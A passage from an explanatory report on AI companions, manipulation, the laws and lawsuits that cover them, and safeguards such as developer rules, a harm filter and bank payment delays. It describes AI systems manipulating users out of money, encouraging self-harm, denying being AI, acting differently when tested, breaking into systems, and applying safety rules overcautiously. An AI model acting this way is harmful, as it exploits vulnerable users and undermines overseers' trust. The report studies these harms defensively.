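- the behaviour had a serious effect on her;
- the defendant knew, or ought to have known, that it would.

A serious effect means that she either feared violence on at least two occasions or suffered serious alarm or distress that substantially affected her daily life.

Personal connection covers spouses, partners, former partners, relatives and people who share parental responsibility for a child. Margaret may think of her companion as her husband, but the Act requires a relationship between two people, and software isn't a person in law. The company is a legal person, but it can't be her partner or relative. The offence therefore wouldn't cover the companion or the company, even if the companion had spent two years deciding whom she could see.

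The Domestic Abuse Act 2021 also limits domestic abuse to behaviour between people who are personally connected. It includes economic abuse, defined as behaviour that substantially harms someone's ability to acquire, use or keep money or property, or to obtain goods or services. The definition doesn't create a separate offence, so prosecutors use section 76 instead.

Her son is a relative, so he could commit the offence through the companion, for example by using the main login to make it question every purchase, refuse her taxi fares and report to him each evening. Using software would be no defence. He could argue that he believed he was acting in her best interests and that his behaviour was reasonable, which would be plausible if she had just lost £40,000 to a stranger. He couldn't use that defence if he had made her fear violence.

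A former boyfriend who torments a woman with AI-written reports is also personally connected to her, because Parliament removed the requirement for former partners to live together. Section 76 does not cover a paid carer who is not a relative. If the carer took Margaret's money, prosecutors could charge them with fraud by abuse of position, which requires dishonesty but no family tie.

### American companion, consumer and product law

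California and New York have laws specifically on AI companions, but neither would help Margaret much. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires companies to remind users at the start of a conversation, and every three hours in a long one, that they aren't talking to a human. Companies must also have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, has similar requirements and adds protections for children, such as a reminder every three hours to take a break. The California law also lets people injured by a violation sue for the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation.

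Margaret wasn't suicidal and always knew that her companion was software, so the company could obey both laws and still take her savings. An early version of the California bill came closer to addressing manipulation. It would have required companies to take reasonable steps to avoid rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, but legislators dropped that requirement.

Consumer protection law is broader. Federal law and most state laws ban unfair or deceptive business practices, and a false claim that the service is about to close is a simple case of deception. State attorneys general can seek penalties for each violation, up to $2,500 apiece in California. A company that sent one such claim to each of 10,000 people could face $25 million in penalties there if a court counted each one as a violation.

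California also lets people aged 65 or over sue a person or company that takes their property by undue influence, which the statute defines as excessive persuasion that overcomes their free will and produces an unfair result. This law fits Margaret's case unusually well, but her lawyers would still have to convince a court that a chatbot's persuasion counts as the company's.

Product liability is the main theory in the lawsuits over deaths. In California, a product can be defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use. A company can also be liable for failing to warn about a danger. But American courts generally don't allow such claims for purely financial loss, so Margaret's claim would probably fail. *Stealing Hearts & Data* (2026), a law review article, describes a retiree with confusion after a stroke who sets out to visit a Meta chatbot that he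 believes is a young woman, falls on the way and dies. His family's loss would not be purely financial, but it would be hard to prove that the chatbot's design caused the fall.

### Where the American lawsuits stand

The most important ruling so far came before trial in Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character.AI and Google over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III. In 2025, Judge Anne Conway let Garcia's claims of negligence, product liability and wrongful death proceed, but rejected a claim that the company had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, according to The Indian Express' *Gavalas vs Gemini*. Conway treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, not the ideas its characters expressed. Her ruling meant only that Garcia could win if she proved her allegations. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so a jury may never decide whether the chatbot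 caused Setzer's death.

The table shows the main cases in early December 2026. Except for the rulings mentioned, everything in it is an allegation or a procedural step.

| Case | What the plaintiffs allege | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia v Character.AI and Google | The app fostered dependency and lacked safeguards | Agreement to settle, not final in October |
| Kentucky v Character.AI | The company put engagement before children's safety | Pending |
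| Pennsylvania v Character.AI | A chatbot posed as a licensed psychiatrist | Pending |
| Gavalas v Google | Gemini's design reinforced a man's delusions and led to his suicide | No reported ruling on the claims |
| Florida and at least eight other states v OpenAI | ChatGPT harms children and misleads adults | Pending |
| Elmfelt, Doe and other individuals v OpenAI | Harm from bad advice, delusions or stalking | Pending, with an early order on chat logs in Doe's case |

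In October, Kentucky released allegations from its case that it had previously kept secret. According to one, a chatbot called a user who was worried about their weight "a whale" and suggested starving for a week or two (Oberoi, 2026, *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*). The complaint doesn't give the users' ages or the full circumstances. Character.ai has since restricted open-ended chats for minors, and Oberoi couldn't reproduce the behaviour.

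On 1 June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Stan (2026) reports in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* that more than 20 lawsuits against the company were pending by then. Stan also reports that courts have rejected chatbot companies' attempts to use Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, as a defense. This makes sense because a chatbot's replies come from the company's own system.

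International Business Times' *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits From Multiple States Over Claims ChatGPT Harms Children* (2026) names seven more states that sued along with Iowa in October. OpenAI said it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it. California sued separately in November, but Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) shows that its case is mainly about OpenAI's agents breaking into another company's systems. It shouldn't count as a case about manipulating users, although it relies on the same state unfair competition law as the Gavalas complaint. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that no court has ruled on California's case.

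### What Character.AI's bankruptcy does to the claims

Character.AI is in US Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets it keep operating under court supervision while it sells its assets. The filing automatically pauses most private lawsuits against the company. Five families had reached settlements with it, but CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy* describes these as preliminary. F-NEWS's *Character.AI ist insolvent*, a German report citing Reuters, says the companies hadn't paid the settlements. The families may now have to wait alongside the company's other creditors.

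Character.AI may have little money to divide among its creditors. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, and Disney has agreed to pay it $20 million, mainly for a licence to Character.AI's technology, which is less than three months of those losses. The sale of the platform should bring in more, if the court approves it. Creditors with security over the company's assets normally get paid first. Families with injury claims usually have no such security, although insurance might cover part of what they are owed.

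The claims made the company harder to sell. Its investment banker approached 28 possible buyers, who liked the product but worried about the lawsuits and regulators, according to The National Law Review's *From Chatbots to Chapter 11*. Legal threats like these give other companies a reason to be careful, but they also shrink the fund that pays people already harmed.

Google is in a better position to pay. Its licensing deal with Character.AI was worth $2.7 billion, and the bankruptcy doesn't automatically end claims against Google. Families whose settlements involve both companies will therefore want to know how much each company promised, but the parties haven't made those amounts public.

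State governments can do more than private claimants during a bankruptcy. Kentucky and Pennsylvania may be able to continue their cases and get orders that stop harmful practices, because the pause on lawsuits has an exception for regulators. They can't collect a money judgment from the company's assets in the meantime. Forty states were negotiating a settlement in October and wanted any buyer to improve the app's safety features.

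A buyer can ask the court for a sale order that transfers the assets "free and clear" of old claims, which would usually stop a family from suing the buyer over something that happened in 2024. Disney made such an order a condition of its deal. But a buyer would still be responsible for its own conduct, so if the platform's buyer kept a dangerous design and it hurt someone next year, that person could sue. It is less clear whether an order against Character.AI would bind the buyer. Kentucky has asked for one that covers successors, but whether it applies to the buyer may depend on the wording of the sale order.

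### What falls between these laws

Small changes to Margaret's case can take it outside one law or another. The table gives the most likely answers.

| Change to the case | EU AI Act | Undue influence | English coercive control offence | US consumer protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A million users each give £10 | Probably not, since each loses little | No, since small gifts need no explanation | No | Yes, if the plea is false |
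| The plea is true | Only if it is still manipulative | Possibly | No | Harder, since nobody lied |
| The companion controls her account and won't pay for visits to her son | Possibly | No, unless she made a gift or contract | No, since it has no personal connection to her | Possibly, as an unfair practice |
| Her son uses it to control her spending | Unlikely, since the Act exempts purely personal use | Yes, for gifts to him | Yes, if it seriously alarms or distresses her | No, since he isn't a business |

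The first row shows why a company might prefer many small pleas to one large one. A million gifts of £10 come to £10 million, but the EU guidelines on Article 5 require a significant effect on each individual. European consumer law has no such threshold, so the guidelines describe it as likely to cover some of what Article 5 leaves out.

The third row shows the most serious gap. An agent that controls someone's money and restricts how she lives could do much of what an abusive husband does, but the English offence would apply to neither the agent nor the company. Adding companies to the list of personal connections would be a clumsy solution, because the offence depends on the victim's fear or distress, which a company's employees may never see. It would be simpler to prohibit companies from restricting customers' access to their own money without good reason, and nobody would have to decide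 whether software can be a partner.

The law can also miss purely financial harm. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software put on the market after 9 December 2026, lets people claim for injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, but not for financial loss alone. If an AI agent has hired strangers to help deceive Margaret, it may be even harder to find anyone who is both guilty and able to pay.

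Most of these laws also depend on somebody noticing. Margaret thinks she saved a friend. She isn't alarmed or distressed, so even a human who manipulated her this gently might not have committed the English offence. Her son can complain to a regulator under the AI Act, as anyone can. But he can't sue in England to recover her money while she is alive and able to decide for herself, unless she asks him to act for her.

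## Which safeguards work, and how well?

Developers' written rules reach more people than any other safeguard, but public tests barely measure whether models follow their rules about manipulation. Filters can block some requests for help manipulating others, though the best results come from a small artificial test. Bank protections such as payment delays can work even after a customer has been persuaded, but hardly anyone has tried them on customers advised by an AI.

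### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) mostly explains the company's values and leaves Claude to apply them. It treats reliance on Claude as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, so relying on Claude for it is fine. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, and considers flattery, manipulation and fostering isolation corrosive. Businesses that build on Claude can give it a persona or restrict its topics, but they may not direct it to use false urgency or threats against users' interests.

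OpenAI relies more on specific rules. The October 2025 version of its *Model Spec* forbids a model from steering users to pursue the model's own agenda, whether by psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts or selective emphasis. If a user says she is lonely, the model may offer to talk but may not say it wishes it could hold her. If she is thinking of dropping all her friends, it should suggest talking to them and should not present itself as the better option.

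OpenAI revised these rules on 29 October 2026. They now include principles on strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). Under new guidance on memory, a model comparing job offers can use a preference that the user mentioned months ago, such as predictable hours, if it makes the assumption visible and lets her correct it. The company's ban on using its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation is unchanged. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* also commits the company to optimising answers for users' benefit, and not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them, which matters more now that ChatGPT carries adverts.

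OpenAI has stricter rules for how ChatGPT treats users aged 13 to 17. With them, ChatGPT should put safety ahead of helpfulness, encourage offline relationships and flatter less, according to Mint's *New OpenAI model spec puts teen protection ahead of helpfulness*. Applying these rules depends on knowing which users are teenagers, and OpenAI's age-estimation software was still at an early stage when the company announced the rules in December 2025.

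The two companies' rules are fairly similar on companionship, and both are weaker where a business gives the instructions. OpenAI's ban on steering covers a model's own agenda, but not that of a bank that wants to sell a fund. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's rules, honesty and objectivity were defaults that a business could override, although the company's usage policies forbade some kinds of deception. Anthropic tells Claude to follow unusual instructions if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for them. A bank that told its assistant to invent deadlines would break both companies' rules, but one that told it to recommend the bank's own fund might not. In Akbulut and colleagues' finance experiment, an AI given only a hidden goal was about as effective at getting people to switch funds as one told to use manipulative tactics.

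Rules can also do harm if a model applies them too readily. Anthropic worries that training Claude to always recommend professional help could teach it to put protecting itself ahead of the user's needs. *AI craziness mitigation efforts* criticizes a safeguard for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as unnecessary and likely to do substantial harm.

### Do models follow the rules?

OpenAI tested its own models on 596 short conversations covering every section of its rules on text, with GPT-5 Thinking grading the replies (Guo and Wolfe, 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*). GPT-4o followed the rules in 72% of the conversations, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%.

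These scores are weak evidence about manipulation. Guo and Wolfe give no separate figure for it or for dependence, and they warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously because they didn't weight the prompts by importance. The prompts describe simple everyday situations in which nobody tries to trick the model. A short conversation also can't show whether a model still behaves well after 200 evenings of use. The test predates the October revision, and OpenAI acknowledges in CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* that current models don't yet fully reflect it.

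Sharma and colleagues' analysis of 1.5 million Claude conversations comes closer to a test in real use, but those conversations took place in December 2025, a month before Anthropic published the constitution. Repeating the analysis now would show whether distortion has become rarer, though not whether the constitution was the reason.

### Manipulation as a dangerous capability

Google DeepMind also asks whether a model has become too good at manipulation. Its Frontier Safety Framework lists "critical capability levels", which are abilities that could lead to severe harm unless the company adds protections. King describes a new, exploratory level for harmful manipulation. A model would reach it if someone could misuse the model to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in direct conversations, in ways that could cause severe harm. Experiments like Akbulut and colleagues' provide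 the evidence for judging whether a model has reached that level.

Google concluded in its safety report for Gemini 3 Pro that the model had not reached this level. That may well be right, but it offers limited reassurance. Akbulut and colleagues tested the same model and found large effects on imaginary investments, so a model can evidently have such effects and still stay below a threshold meant for severe harm. The level also concerns deliberate misuse, so it is a poor guide to an assistant that flatters people because of how its developer trained it.

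Companies disagree about whether manipulation needs a threshold. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks it tracks under its framework, choosing to handle it through rules for models and users. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025, and note that most risk management is still voluntary. They also warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A model that does this could use fewer guilt trips in tests than with customers.

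### The same topic needs opposite answers

An assistant that refused to discuss manipulation would fail many victims of manipulation. It should refuse a request such as "Help me keep someone emotionally hooked on me through repeated messaging." But it should help a person who asks how to set limits with someone who keeps messaging her and expects immediate replies, even though both requests are about the same behaviour.

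Tan, Igarashi and Echizen (2026), in *Agentic Relationship Harm*, tested whether software can treat these two groups differently. They wrote 110 prompts, half from people seeking to manipulate someone and half from people seeking protection. The topics included secrecy, false identities, isolation and requests for money. They gave the prompts to an agent running on Llama 3.2, a small model that people can run on their own computers, and compared three set-ups:

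- the agent with no added safeguard;
- the agent with a general instruction to be safe;
- the agent with a filter designed for harmful relationships.

After the agent writes an answer, the filter uses a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to score it from 0 to 3 for harmful help and for risky actions, and to check it for tactics such as isolation. If either score is 2 or more, or the answer assists a high-risk tactic, the filter replaces the answer with a refusal and advice about respectful communication.

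| | No safeguard | General instruction | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful help to would-be manipulators | 69.1% | 60.0% | 0% |
| Harmful help across all prompts | 35.5% | 30.9% | 0% |
| Protective replies across all prompts | 42.7% | 38.2% | 77.3% |

The filter raised refusals by 33.6 percentage points and protective replies by 39.1 points compared with the general instruction. It left answers to victims unchanged and replaced harmful answers to manipulators with refusals that also recommended honesty and respect. The scoring counted many of these refusals as protective, so the increase in protective replies doesn't mean that victims got much better help.

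The 0% is also weaker evidence than it looks, because GPT-4o-mini both chose which answers to block and graded the rest, so it was bound to find little harm in them. Tan and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade the answers too, and it also found no harmful help after filtering. That is better evidence, although some of the percentages they report for GPT-5.4, such as 48.2% of replies to manipulators, are impossible with 55 prompts. Three people who labelled a sample of 60 answers often disagreed about harm. Their agreement score was 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

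In the main test, the researchers gave the filter labels showing which prompts came from manipulators. A real assistant would not have these labels, and a manipulator could pose as a victim. Without the labels, the filter intervened on 38 of the 55 manipulators' prompts and one of the 55 victims' prompts. That victim had asked whether it was manipulative for a chat partner to say that nobody else understood her. The agent had explained the tactic properly, but the filter misclassified the explanation as help in using it.

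Even with one mistake in 55, the filter could intervene against more innocent people than manipulators, because most people who ask about manipulation are probably not planning it. If 1,000 people ask and 10 of them want to manipulate someone, the filter would intervene against 7 manipulators and 18 innocent people at these rates. Because the error rate is based on only one mistake, the true rate could be anything from about 0.3% to nearly 10%.

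The filter also let through an answer to someone who wanted to "regain control of the conversation" with a person who was pulling away. The answer avoided outright coercion but partly accepted the user's aim. In 40 longer scenarios, harmful help to manipulators fell from 30% to zero with the filter on, but only 60% of victims got a protective reply, because blocking bad answers doesn't make a weak model good at helping people.

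Even so, this filter probably catches much that general content filters miss, since those did badly on romance-baiting chats. It is worth testing on a leading model, with real conversations and no labels. It currently checks only text, so an agent could still save a target's weaknesses to its memory or message her through another tool.

### Protections outside the model

The safeguards described so far might all have failed to protect Margaret, the widow who sent £40,000 to the company behind her companion, because she asked for nothing harmful and believed the plea. But her bank, her son or the design of her account could still have stopped the payment.

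| Protection | What it could stop | What it would miss | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment delay | Decisions made in a rush | Beliefs that outlast the delay | Honest payments arrive late |
| Spending limit | One large loss | Many small payments | Trouble in an emergency |
| Second person's approval | Secret transfers | Abuse by that second person | Privacy and independence |
| Separate adviser and account-holder | An adviser that moves or hides money itself | Bad advice that the user follows herself | Convenience |
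| Disclosure that the partner is an AI | Impersonation of a person | Attachment to a known AI | Some people reject useful help |
| Easy export of records | Staying only to keep one's history | Staying out of affection | Someone else may copy the records |
| Contact with friends | Isolation | Friends who are also deceived | Unwelcome interference |

Disclosure is the only safeguard that researchers have tested substantially with an AI doing the persuading. The evidence for some of the other safeguards comes from banking and gambling, and the rest have no evidence.

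### Delays, limits and a second opinion

Many American states let financial firms delay payments when they suspect that someone is exploiting an older customer. *Deputizing Financial Institutions to Fight Elder Abuse*, by Carlin, Umar and Yi, estimates the effect of these laws using differences in when states adopted them. The study, which was not a randomised trial, found that suspected cases fell by roughly 5%. That is a worthwhile reduction for a cheap measure, but most of the problem remains.

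British banks can now hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual. That might be enough time for a false deadline to pass, or for Margaret to mention the payment to her son. But three days seems short compared with two years of nightly conversation, and her companion could spend them reassuring her. It could also suggest what to tell the bank, as human scammers do. The saver whose rent is due tomorrow could lose her flat because of the delay.

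A spending limit gives people more chances to notice that something is wrong. If Margaret could send no more than £500 a day to a new payee, the £40,000 would take at least 80 days to send. But a company that knew about the limit could stay under it by asking for £10 a week indefinitely.

How well a limit works depends greatly on who can raise it. *Deposit Limit Prompt in Online Gambling for Reducing Gambling Intensity* (Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring, 2019) found, in a trial of 4,328 online gamblers, that prompting people to set a deposit limit of any size didn't reduce their losses. Stricter commitments have done better. *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2006) describes a trial in which 710 customers of a Philippine bank were offered an account that locked their savings until a date or target they had chosen. Although only 28% accepted, after a year average savings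 among everyone offered the account had grown by 81 percentage points more than in a comparison group.

Under OpenAI's Model Spec, a user's later instruction overrides an earlier one, as the blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. If a user has told the model not to let her order sweets on impulse, it should check with her first, but it should place the order if she says she knows about the rule and wants a lava cake anyway. thezvi would like people to be able to bind themselves more firmly. OpenAI's approach is probably right for cake, but it also means that a limit she sets inside the assistant to protect her savings lasts only until someone persuades her to cancel it. It would be safer for the bank to enforce the limit and make her wait a few days before raising it.

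Requiring a second person's approval would have stopped Margaret's gift if her son had refused. But it would be a disaster for someone whose abusive partner was the approver. American brokers instead ask customers to name a trusted contact. The firm can call that person if it suspects exploitation, but the contact can't block or make trades. This seems a better default for an AI agent too, if the customer can change the contact privately. No published trial seems to have tested it with an AI.

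### Keeping the adviser away from the money

Bernard Madoff's investment fraud lasted for decades partly because his own firm claimed to hold his clients' assets and wrote their statements. If an independent firm had been responsible for holding the money, it could have told clients that most of it wasn't there. The fake trading platforms in romance-baiting scams depend on the same arrangement.

An AI that gives advice, makes payments and reports the results could mislead its user in a similar way. If the assistant that recommends a fund can't move money, and the user's statements come straight from the bank, she can at least see what happened. Splitting these roles between two agents would protect her very little if both came from the same company and shared the same memory and sales target. Separation also doesn't prevent persuasion. The chatbots that promoted sponsored books swayed users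 through recommendations alone.

### Disclosure and warnings

A large field experiment suggests that people react strongly when they learn that a salesperson is a machine. In *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong, Fang and Qu, 2019), an Asian financial company phoned more than 6,200 customers about renewing loans. A voice chatbot sold as many loans as skilled staff did when it didn't disclose that it was a chatbot. When it disclosed this at the start of the call, purchases fell by nearly 80%.

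Disclosure protects people from bad loans but also puts them off good ones. The researchers attributed the fall in loan uptake partly to customers' belief that the bot knew less and cared less. People have had seven more years to get used to talking to machines, so the effect may well be smaller now. Disclosure also works only if the AI tells the truth, and the models that Gressel and colleagues instructed to pose as humans denied being an AI every time. New York and California require companion apps to remind users that they are talking to an AI, but most users, including Margaret, already know this.

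Disclosing a conflict of interest is less reliable. In Salvi and colleagues' study, most shoppers chose a sponsored book despite the labels and the warning. With human advisers, disclosure can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) paid advisers more when the people they advised overestimated the value of a jar of coins. Advisers who had to disclose this incentive exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to compensate. Disclosure wouldn't make a language model feel entitled to exaggerate, but it might make the company writing the model's instructions feel that way.

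Specific, well-timed warnings, like those in Smith and colleagues' interface, look more promising. They would be harder to provide in practice, because someone independent has to read the conversation and know about the hidden incentive, and a bank has little reason to install a tool that interrupts its sales pitch.

People may also stop reading warnings that appear too often. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) studied more than 25 million browser warnings. Chrome users ignored fewer than a quarter of the warnings about malicious or fraudulent sites, but 70% of those about security certificates, which are often false alarms. The effects of training also fade. *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?* (Burke, Kieffer, Mottola and Perez-Arce, 2022) found that short online lessons made people less susceptible to investment fraud, but the effect lasted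 three months only if they got a reminder.

### Leaving, and having someone to ask

Britain's Current Account Switch Service moves a customer's payments to a new bank within seven working days and redirects any that go to the old account. If Daniel could leave his payment agent in the same time, about nine calendar days, his payday loan would cost about £173 instead of £576. If the old account kept working until the switch, as it does under this scheme, he might not need to borrow at all.

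No comparable service moves five years of budgets, instructions and conversations from one AI agent to another. Exporting old chats would be a start, but only if another company's software could use the file. Export would do less for someone attached to an AI companion, since a new model might have all the memories and still not feel like the same character. It also creates a risk for anyone whose partner knows their password, because the partner could download years of private conversations in a few minutes.

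Contact with friends is the hardest protection to provide. Anthropic and OpenAI both want their models to support users' other relationships, but no published trial seems to have tested whether encouragement from a model leads users to see more of their friends. A model can suggest that Margaret ring her son, but she may just keep talking to the model. More practically, her bank could hold the £40,000 and ask whether she has discussed it with anyone outside the app.
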